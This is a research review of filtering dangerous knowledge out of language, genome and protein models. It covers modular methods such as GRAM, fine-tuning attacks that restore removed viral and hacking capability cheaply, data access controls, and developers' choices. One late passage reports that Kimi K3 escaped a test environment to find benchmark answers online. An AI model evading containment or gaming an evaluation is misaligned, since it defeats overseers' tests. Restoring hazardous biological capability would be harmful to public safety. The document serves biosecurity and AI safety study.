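| After fine-tuning, filtering | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| After fine-tuning, adapters | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| After fine-tuning, GRAM | 1.09 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Under all three methods, larger models fell further behind the unfiltered model, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, whereas larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge and so lose more when text on that subject is missing.

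The improvement after fine-tuning is less impressive because the attacker's text budget stayed fixed as the models grew. At the smallest model size, the budget equaled about a fifth of the text on each subject in the unfiltered model's training data. At the largest, it equaled about 0.2%. An attacker with a fixed amount of text would find the larger model harder to restore, but these figures don't show what would happen if the budget grew with the model.

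Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A ratio of 0.42 means the largest filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model with five billion parameters trained on about 42 billion tokens. The smallest model's ratio of 0.67 looks worse, but it corresponds to an unfiltered model with only 50 million parameters trained on about 0.65 billion tokens. If a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of skill, a large model might reach that level even with the module deleted.

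GRAM's virology score at the largest size is misleading. With the module on, it scored 1.51, as if it had trained for 1.5 times as long as the unfiltered model. At smaller sizes, gradients from general text had mixed into the modules' updates and weakened them, so the researchers compensated by showing the models three or four times as much restricted text. They fixed the mixing for the largest model but kept the extra text. They also trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, so they can't tell how much those scores vary by chance.

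### Switching on several modules at once

A developer might want to give a government laboratory a model that knows both virology and nuclear physics. A single GRAM model with four modules, each on or off, has 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. A developer using filtering would need 16 pretraining runs to cover the same combinations.

Adapters interfered with one another when combined, although in theory they offer the same 16 settings, because the developer can add several corrections to the base model at once. Roland and colleagues compared both methods with only virology turned on and with all four subjects turned on.

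| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | Adapters, virology only | Adapters, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

With all four adapters on, the model got worse at general text and at virology, and its cybersecurity score rose by only 0.07. GRAM lost a little general performance when its modules were combined, but it did well on all four subjects even though it had never trained with all the modules on.

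Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Each adapter learns to correct the base model on its own, which could explain why four corrections together push the activations too far, but GRAM's four modules weren't trained to work together either. The occasional general batches may help by training each module to have little effect on ordinary text. The physical form of the added weights probably matters less. Roland and colleagues also trained adapters with GRAM's method and small groups of neurons with the adapter method, and the scores with single subjects depended on the training method and hardly at all on the form.

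A developer who wants only a few combinations of subjects could train a separate adapter for each combination, on text from all of its subjects. GRAM's advantage matters most when there are many subjects and customers want unpredictable combinations of them.

### Training with half the labels missing

GRAM also had an advantage when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training text. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so their base models were trained on half of the virology, cybersecurity and other restricted text. GRAM also trained on the unlabelled half, but with every module on and every weight trainable. The table gives the results for models with 400 million parameters and all restricted subjects removed.

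| | General text | Removed subjects | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

GRAM removed far more here than filtering, the standard that other methods are supposed to approximate. The likely reason is absorption, as in the Spanish experiment. Once the virology module had learned some virology from labelled papers, it also took up much of what the model learned from unlabelled ones. This result is more persuasive than the Spanish one because the subjects were real academic fields.

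However, fine-tuning cut GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. Some knowledge from the unlabelled text had evidently reached the general weights, where a little training could bring it out.

The comparison also puts filtering at somewhat of a disadvantage. A developer with labels for half of its text would normally train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest. The classifier would miss some documents, but far fewer than half. Its mistakes would also follow a pattern. For example, it might catch virology in journal articles but miss it in lecture notes, leaving the module with few labelled lecture notes to learn from. Such errors could weaken absorption, and Roland and colleagues list them as a question for future work. SGTM's test on Wikipedia is somewhat reassuring, because the labels came from a real classifier and SGTM still removed slightly more biology knowledge than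 filtering did.

### Obstacles to using GRAM

All the results for GRAM are losses of base models on held-out text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation remains after the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. If the virology module is on during fine-tuning, some of its knowledge might pass into the general weights. If it is off, it might no longer work well with the changed model when switched on later. The developer would also have to teach the model when to refuse, and presumably check that it refuses correctly in all 16 settings.

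Switching a module off is also less secure than deleting it. A company that serves many kinds of customer from one GRAM model has to keep all the modules on its servers, so a thief who copied the weights would get the hazardous ones too. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete those modules first, and restoring the hazardous knowledge is then about as hard for an attacker as it would be with a filtered model.

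Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it will. A developer would have to commit to GRAM and choose the subjects before an expensive pretraining run, because the method cannot move knowledge into a new module afterwards. With a filtered base model, the developer can wait to train an adapter until a customer asks for it. The evidence so far favours adapters, unless a developer needs to combine many subjects or has poor labels.

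### A removable set of neurons for each document

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method called NULLs, which separates knowledge by individual source, such as a single Wikipedia article, rather than using one module per subject. The model has a pool of extra neurons, and each source uses its own small selection of them. A formula uses the source's identifier to choose these neurons in a way that looks random, so articles on related subjects get unrelated selections.

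Because the selections overlap, a limited pool can serve a huge number of sources. For example, a hypothetical pool of 100 neurons, with ten per article, allows about 17 trillion selections. The developer can remove an article's knowledge without changing any weights by no longer using its selection, or remove it permanently by setting the weights of those neurons to zero.

Switching off an article's neurons made the model lose most of the facts that appeared only in that article. Unlearning methods applied after training damaged these facts and facts shared with other articles at about the same rate.

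NULLs builds on a design from *Memorization Sinks* (2025). The design needs consistent labels because the same neurons have to be on each time the model trains on a given text. When half of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, the design isolated the text much less well.

NULLs' focus on single sources is a drawback for removing dangerous knowledge. If a fact about a virus appears in 20 papers, the general weights can learn it as shared knowledge, so switching off one paper would not remove it. GRAM addresses this by keeping much of the restricted text from updating the general weights, and Roland and colleagues think this difference may be important. NULLs seems better suited to removing a particular book or a person's private records than a field like virology.

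## Filtered models of genomes and proteins

Biologists also train models on biological sequences instead of text. A genomic language model learns from DNA, which is written in an alphabet of four letters, and a protein language model learns from proteins, which are written in an alphabet of about 20 letters that stand for amino acids. Both learn to predict missing letters from the others, and in doing so learn which sequences are plausible in nature. This helps researchers predict the effect of a mutation or design a new protein, but it could also help someone alter a dangerous virus.

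Developers usually publish the weights of genome and protein models, so safeguards that depend on a server are of little use. Most developers have filtered the training data instead. Filtering sequences is much easier than filtering text, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can exclude every virus that infects people by looking up a label, whereas filtering text requires a classifier to decide whether a document such as a lecture transcript counts as virology.

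### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the ESM3 family of protein models that its developers trained for public release. Protein models tend to do better on proteins that resemble many of their training sequences, so the developers removed proteins of concern and similar sequences. They listed about four million viral proteins and about 187,000 proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, then deleted the 10.6 million training sequences that matched any of these proteins closely enough. ESM3 also accepts keywords that describe what a protein should do, and the developers deleted the 14% of keywords that related to viruses or toxins.

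To measure the effect, Hayes and colleagues trained a second model with the same compute and no filter. They compared the two on 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations change a protein. A protein model can predict such effects without having seen any measurements. The researchers hide one position in the protein and compare the probabilities the model gives to the mutant and original letters there:

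score = log p(mutant letter) − log p(original letter)

A very negative score means the mutation is implausible according to the model, so the protein will probably work less well. The researchers rank the mutations by score and compare this ranking with the laboratory's. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Filtering lowered the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for the others. It had little effect on predictions of viral proteins' shapes. The loss was well targeted, but the unfiltered model wasn't very good with viral proteins either. An older statistical method that uses no deep learning did better on them than ESM3-open, so the filter withheld little that wasn't already available elsewhere.

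*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes Evo 2, a genomic model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people) but kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), the exclusion was meant to avoid spreading the ability to design or manipulate viruses that cause human disease.

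Evo 2's developers measured the effect by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between, so a model that guesses randomly among DNA's four letters has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was higher on the excluded viruses than on bacteriophages. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*, the model produced only random DNA when prompted for excluded viruses. These results show that Evo 2 is bad at modeling those viruses, but not how much of that is due to the filter, because some viruses may be harder to predict than others and there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

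### Fine-tuning Evo 2 on excluded viruses

Black and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect people, and kept 12 more for testing. They fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages as a control. They withheld their code and some details of the method as a precaution. The table shows the median perplexity of each model.

| | Original Evo 2 | Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | Fine-tuned on human viruses |
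|---|---|---|---|
| The 110 viruses used in fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.73 | 2.16 |
| The 12 other viruses | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.55 |

The original model was barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on the 110 viruses, but the model had just trained on those genomes and may largely have memorised them. On the other 12, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. To save compute, the researchers had cut the length of DNA the model could process at once from about a million letters to 4,096. They suspect that this slightly damaged the model, in which case some of the improvement may only have reversed that damage.

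A second test gives better evidence that some general ability returned. The researchers tested whether the models could predict which mutations help the virus behind Covid-19 escape antibodies, although none of the models had trained on its genome. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing scores 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8. The researchers did not test whether any of the models could design a virus, which was the developers' main worry.

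Black and colleagues say that fine-tuning can "rescue" capabilities, which implies that Evo 2 would have had them without the filter, but nobody knows whether it would. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would also score 0.59, fine-tuning undid the filter completely on this test. If it would score 0.75, most of the protection remained. The same doubt applies to a case study in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, in which a person with no expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to fine-tune Evo 2 on human viruses. The case study still suggests that lack of skill will stop fewer people than it used to.

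### Protein models with unfiltered twins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, supplied the missing comparison in October 2026. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models share the design of ESM-2, an earlier member of the ESM family. Each trained on about 315 billion tokens drawn from a database of nearly 50 million proteins, either in full or after one of four filters:

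| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect people | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers skipped the two narrowest filters at the largest model size, which left 23 models. The labels were good but not perfect. For example, the database listed no human host for three viruses that cause disease in people, so the researchers had to add them by hand.

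The next table compares models trained without any viral data with unfiltered models of the same size. It shows the rise in loss on 5,161 viral proteins and the change in correlation on 31 sets of mutation measurements.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, viral proteins | Change in correlation, viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
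| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

On proteins from other organisms, the loss changed by at most 0.008. The changes in correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models, and they are fairly close to the fall of 0.11 in ESM3-open. A third test measured how well the models predict which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering lowered the largest model's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly raised it on other proteins.

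As with language models, filtering did more damage in larger models, because unfiltered models learn much more about viruses as they grow. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

These averages overstate the protection, because most of the damage fell on a single family of viruses. In the largest model trained without viruses, that family accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. The unfiltered models also predicted that family best, so filtering could reduce performance more there. At 650 million parameters, pathogens on government control lists accounted for 15% of the viral test proteins but less than 6% of the rise in loss. The filter therefore had the least effect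 on some of the viruses that people most want to exclude, perhaps because the unfiltered models also predicted them poorly.

### Less than $80 to restore the largest model

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, for up to 1.31 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the pretraining budget. A model counted as recovered once it matched its unfiltered counterpart. The researchers tested the models only at intervals, so they give a range for the compute needed to recover. The table covers models trained with the widest filter and uses the researchers' price of $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations.

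| Parameters | Compute to recover the loss on viral proteins | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | About $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | About $15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Up to 650 million parameters, these low figures are for bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, on which performance recovered more slowly than on viruses that infect people. At that size, recovering performance on the pathogens on control lists took 1.2–1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $5. Mutation prediction also recovered sooner than the loss did, at a cost of $16–23 at three billion parameters.

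The recovery seems more complete than in Glarou and Jaggi's language models, which matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers but still did worse on medical questions. In this study, the researchers further trained the largest models on laboratory measurements and tested them on viral proteins. The restored model's correlation was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while an unrestored filtered model's was 0.063 lower. Restoring the viral knowledge made the models slightly worse on other proteins, but by far less than they improved on viral ones.

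Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising compute needed to restore capability could become an obstacle for much larger models. Whether it does depends on why the compute rises. The three-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million one. Dividing the larger model's range by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9 exaFLOPs, which overlaps with the smaller model's 4.1–4.6. The two may have needed about the same number of tokens, so the increase may come only from model size. If compute kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times as large would still cost less than $8,000.

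Among the smaller models, the larger ones clearly needed more tokens. Every model had the same amount of pretraining, so those tokens were also a larger share of it. Rathi and Radford instead found that this share fell as language models grew. The studies may disagree partly because language-model researchers usually give larger models more pretraining data.

The protein study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and ESM-2 is worse at viral proteins than other designs. They also stopped training after 150,000 steps, whereas ESM-2's developers continued to 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when they stopped, so longer training would probably have made the filter look more effective and might also have made recovery harder.

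### Comparison with language models

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would also cost less than $100. But the language model didn't fully recover with that much fine-tuning, whereas the protein models recovered fully. Filtering by organism misses very little, so poor filtering can't explain why the protein models were so easy to restore. A better text classifier may therefore not make a language model much harder to restore if the attacker has good data.

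Filtering is also less useful if a model can infer the removed material from what remains. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Evo 2 on excluded viruses while holding back one species. After less than an hour on a single H100 chip, the model's perplexity on that species had fallen to the level of harmless DNA from its original training data, because the model had learned enough from closely related species in the same genus. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes this line of work as evidence that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers. If the model never saw the viruses, it seems more accurate to say that it knows general patterns that also apply to them.

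More distant relatives help much less. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, even though it still trained on the others. Removing similar proteins from other organisms along with the viruses increased the damage from 0.173 to about 0.26 at three billion parameters, but made no measurable difference at 35 million. Larger models seem better able to use these similarities, so developers would need to filter more widely as models grow.

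Some newer protein models look up related sequences each time they make a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may work less well for these models, because a user could supply the missing proteins without any fine-tuning. Filtered language models have the same weakness when someone puts a document containing the missing information in the prompt.

The most important difference from language models is how easily an attacker can get the data. With a language model, an attacker may spend far more on finding and selecting good text than on training. But most of the relevant viral sequences are already in public databases, with the same labels that developers use to exclude them. The protein study therefore counted the data as free, which is reasonable for viral proteins but would be less reasonable for unpublished laboratory results.

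Filtering also deprives legitimate researchers of useful capabilities. Black and colleagues point out that models with knowledge of viruses could help with gene therapy and with vaccine design, especially early in a pandemic. A vaccine laboratory could restore the missing knowledge as easily as an attacker could, so the filter is less of a burden on science, but only because it is so easy to remove.

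### Restricting the data

If public data makes a filter easy to undo, one response is to make some of that data harder to get. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea in connection with the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026) proposed that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Almost everything else would stay open, and governments would regularly review the restrictions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the plan to how institutions handle sensitive health records.

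*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, so that controls can match the risk. Similarly, under existing US guidance for federally funded research, data repositories should match their security to the sensitivity of what they hold, though the guidance also treats research data as a public good (National Academies, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025).

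The protein study gives this approach some support. A model learned little about a virus family from other families, so Maiwald and colleagues expect controls on one family's data to limit what models can do with that family and to leave other research mostly unaffected. But the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that restricting data on a single species would achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed public.

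Access controls look more promising for data that doesn't exist yet, such as new measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus, because they can't recall sequences that people have already downloaded. An approved laboratory could still train an open model further on the restricted data, adding the missing capability for its own work without the developer having to build a second version. The laboratory would then have to protect the resulting weights as carefully as the data.

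NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controlling access to the models as well. Developers would sort their tools by risk, verify that users have a legitimate purpose and give access accordingly. This resembles the trusted-access programmes for language models. It only works if the developer keeps the weights private, which many biologists would see as a serious loss, since they are used to running and modifying open models themselves.

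Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told a US standards agency that it expected no consensus on which measures, including data restrictions, would best reduce the risks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of how the data levels would have worked early in that outbreak, when scientists around the world needed the new virus's genome immediately. A system that took weeks to approve users could delay vaccines, so it would need a way to release data quickly in an emergency.

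## Use by developers and the dispute over stronger models

Most published experiments on filtering used language models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Companies that train much larger models also filter out some dangerous knowledge, but they have published little about their methods or results.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report released with the model, describes using safety classifiers to remove hazardous text from the training data, including text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reused this filter for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. The gpt-oss model card, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), emphasizes hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The card gives no figure for how much text the filter removed. Stella Biderman, who heads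 EleutherAI, told Fortune that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

OpenAI published more about how well gpt-oss resisted attack. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests.

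Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. In biology, gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better than other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for releasing the model.

An attack that combines training with web search is more realistic than fine-tuning on a fixed set of papers. But comparing gpt-oss with o3 can't isolate the effect of the filter, because the two models differ in much more than their training data. Isolating it would require running the same attack on an unfiltered gpt-oss. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, said in August 2025 that he found it hard to reconcile OpenAI's negative results on filtering with the positive ones from his own team and Anthropic.

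Google and Meta describe more general filters. Google's model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model family from 2025, mentions removing child sexual abuse material, some personal information, and text that did not meet its quality and safety policies. Google also tested the models with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science and judged their knowledge to be low. Small models know little about most specialised subjects, so without an unfiltered Gemma to compare, nobody outside Google can tell whether filtering contributed to this result.

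In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes excluding websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, along with known adult sites. This is closer to the old website blocklists than to a filter for dangerous knowledge, since a virology paper on a university's website would presumably get through.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Xiaomi also publish the weights of capable models, but there seems to be no comparable account of whether they removed knowledge about weapons or hacking from their 2026 releases. They may filter without announcing it, as Biderman suspects some American companies do.

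### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists filtering and cleaning training data first among its example safeguards. Others include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and giving people access in stages.

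Companies that sign the code can choose among these safeguards, so they don't have to filter. The code calls for the chosen safeguards to be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. That should make filtering more attractive to companies that publish their weights. But the code sets no standard for how much a filter must remove or how long its effects must withstand fine-tuning.

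China has focused on exports. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The proposal could give Chinese developers of open-weight models another reason to limit their models' hacking skills, but it is unclear how it would apply to a general-purpose model.

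Some politicians would go further than filtering out a few subjects. At a British parliamentary hearing that month, Sarah Edwards MP asked why models need to train on everything in the world if a government department wants them only for specific tasks. One reason is that models learn language and reasoning from very broad data, so a model trained only on benefits paperwork, for example, would probably handle it poorly.

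### Moonshot's hacking test

The most informative published figures for a very large model come from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. On 23 October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November.

During development, Moonshot found that hacking material had ended up in two later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, which comes between the main part of pretraining and the training that produces an assistant. The other was reinforcement learning, where some tasks involved looking for software vulnerabilities. The company removed this material from both stages and kept its general programming data.

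Moonshot then tested how well several models could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking material removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

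The removal doubled the new model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved more than twice as many as K3. Its success rate was 48 percentage points higher than K3's; without the removal, the gap would have been 57 points.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability, not to remove all cyber knowledge from the model. On its own test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, while the released version falls slightly short. If the test is a good guide to real attacks, an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model would gain less from the released version than from the unfiltered one.

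Nobody outside Moonshot has verified its figures. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested the older K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June 2026. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would be a useful check on the company's figures.

The result is also weaker evidence about pretraining filters than it appears. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so the main pretraining run had presumably finished before anyone removed the hacking material. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts late. A model filtered from the start might have done considerably worse on the hacking tasks.

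### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

Anthropic decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons, despite its August 2025 experiment with the method. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, publicly explained the decision in early 2026. He acknowledged that filtering could protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights.

But when Anthropic removed only the text directly about such weapons, Wei said, the models lost relatively little capability in those subjects. Removing more gave mixed results. He thought a filter broad enough to work would probably have to remove much of ordinary biology and chemistry, and the harm to science might outweigh the reduction in risk.

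Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data as well, but this "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. It can update the classifiers when somebody finds a new jailbreak, whereas changing a pretraining filter requires retraining the model.

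This seemed to some readers to contradict Chen and colleagues, who had presented filtering as a success. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given how small the effect was. A drop of 2.9 percentage points is encouraging for an experiment but is far from enough to make a capable model safe.

O'Brien replied that Wei had left out most of what other researchers would need to judge the claim. He asked how much harmless biology the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own experiments, adding more general biology text had made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also asked whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or had partly extrapolated from simpler ones.

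These are reasonable questions, especially because Wei described some of the drawbacks as predictions. Still, Anthropic can train and test much larger models than O'Brien's team could, and it may have seen problems that don't appear in a model with seven billion parameters. Outsiders can't judge its results until it publishes them.

The two also had different standards of success. By one unconfirmed account, Anthropic filtered some weapons text out of the data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the level at which company policy requires stricter protections. Tests couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level anyway. Staying below it even with search tools is a very demanding goal for a leading model, and a filter could fail at that and still make the model noticeably less useful to an attacker.

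To limit the harm to science, O'Brien suggested model branching, in which the removed biology is added back only for registered biologists. More than 99% of users would get the general version, whose knowledge of biology might stop at about the first year of a doctorate. The plan is worthwhile only if filtering weakens the general version enough, and Wei's account casts doubt on whether it does.

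### Looking up what the filter removed

Wei's point about tools leads to a more general objection. Even if a filter removed all dangerous knowledge without damaging anything else, a model that can search the web, read what it finds and reason about it could still help somebody make a weapon. The developer would have to train the model not to do this or monitor its use, and critics ask what the filter adds if those safeguards work.

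One argument for filtering is that classifiers don't always work. When a jailbreak gets past a classifier, an unfiltered model can often answer from memory in a single reply, whereas a filtered one has to find the information first. Each search gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse. Rathi and Radford pointed out that long written reasoning also gives a monitor more to read.

None of this helps when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, where they can connect it to any search tool.

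It is unclear how much search helps a filtered model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the right abstract in the prompt, their filtered model did nearly as well as an unfiltered one. On the open web, a model has to write the right query and choose between conflicting sources, and both are harder without background knowledge.

Practical know-how may be especially hard to find. An experiment can fail for reasons that no single paper fully explains, though researchers mention parts of the explanation in theses, methods sections and forum posts. A model can learn from thousands of these remarks during pretraining, while a search usually returns a few pages at a time. But some know-how has never been written down, so even an unfiltered model won't have learned it.

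Agents weaken the argument from difficulty because they can search for hours without help. They also sometimes search when nobody wants them to. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. A developer that relies on a filter would have to assume that its model may look for the missing information unprompted.

By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had come to think that *Deep Ignorance* was wrong to play down the help a model gives to someone who can already find the documents. He blamed the mistake on imagining future models as chatbots like those of summer 2025. He pointed out that he knows how to program and still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. Someone who could in principle find and read every relevant paper might benefit from an agent in the same way.

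### Inferring the missing facts

A model might also infer the knowledge that was filtered out from evidence in the remaining text. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between several known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards the model could often say that the city was Paris, and it could answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning first.

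In other experiments, models trained on individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the mathematical function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, particularly for complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. Stronger models might therefore recover more of what a filter removes.

However, the task in these experiments was easier than reconstructing a missing piece of virology. The model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to link the code number to the city, and every training example contained a clue. A filter removes the fact itself, and the remaining clues may be rare, indirect or absent.

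Some people argue more broadly that a sufficiently intelligent model should be able to rediscover the dangerous facts, since humans first discovered them without reading about them. But humans discovered many of them through years of experiments. The effect of a particular change to a virus depends on accidents of evolution, so a model can't work it out by reasoning alone if it hasn't been given the measurements. Filtering probably works less well for explosives, because more of what makes them work follows from general chemistry.

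Tests on language models have so far found little evidence that larger models can work out what filtering removed. Filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as model size increased to 1.8 billion parameters in one study and five billion in another. But these were base models not trained in long reasoning, and the researchers mostly measured how well they predicted text. A better test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same reasoning training, then check which missing facts the filtered one could derive when allowed to reason at length without access to search.

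### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can teach a model techniques that no document in its training data describes, and filtering text does not prevent the model from discovering them.

Hacking suits this kind of training because a program can often check immediately whether an attack worked. Developers can remove the hacking tasks, as Moonshot did, but the remaining tasks may still teach skills that are useful for hacking. A model that learns to read unfamiliar code, use a command line and recover from its own mistakes will get better at breaking into software as well as writing it.

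Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, which could explain why its hacking score rose so much even without the hacking material. One puzzle is that its score on the company's own test of long programming projects rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. The two tests may simply differ in difficulty, but an attack is also a chain of steps, and a small improvement in reliability adds up over a long chain. If an attack takes ten independent steps, the chance of completing it is:

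chance of success = (chance of completing one step)¹⁰

This comes to 35% at 90% per step and 82% at 98%. These figures are invented, and their closeness to the scores of K3 and K3.1 Pro doesn't prove that this is what happened. Another possibility is that K3 learned plenty about hacking in pretraining and the additional training made it better at using that knowledge. In that case, an earlier filter might have made a bigger difference.

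Biology offers fewer opportunities for learning by trial and error. A computer can't check in a few seconds whether a laboratory procedure works, so developers mostly rely on written questions, simulations or expert judgement. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve gpt-oss at biology tasks, but the model had a web browser to look up facts. Reinforcement learning on harmless biology could still teach a model to plan experiments and solve laboratory problems, skills that would be equally useful in a dangerous project.

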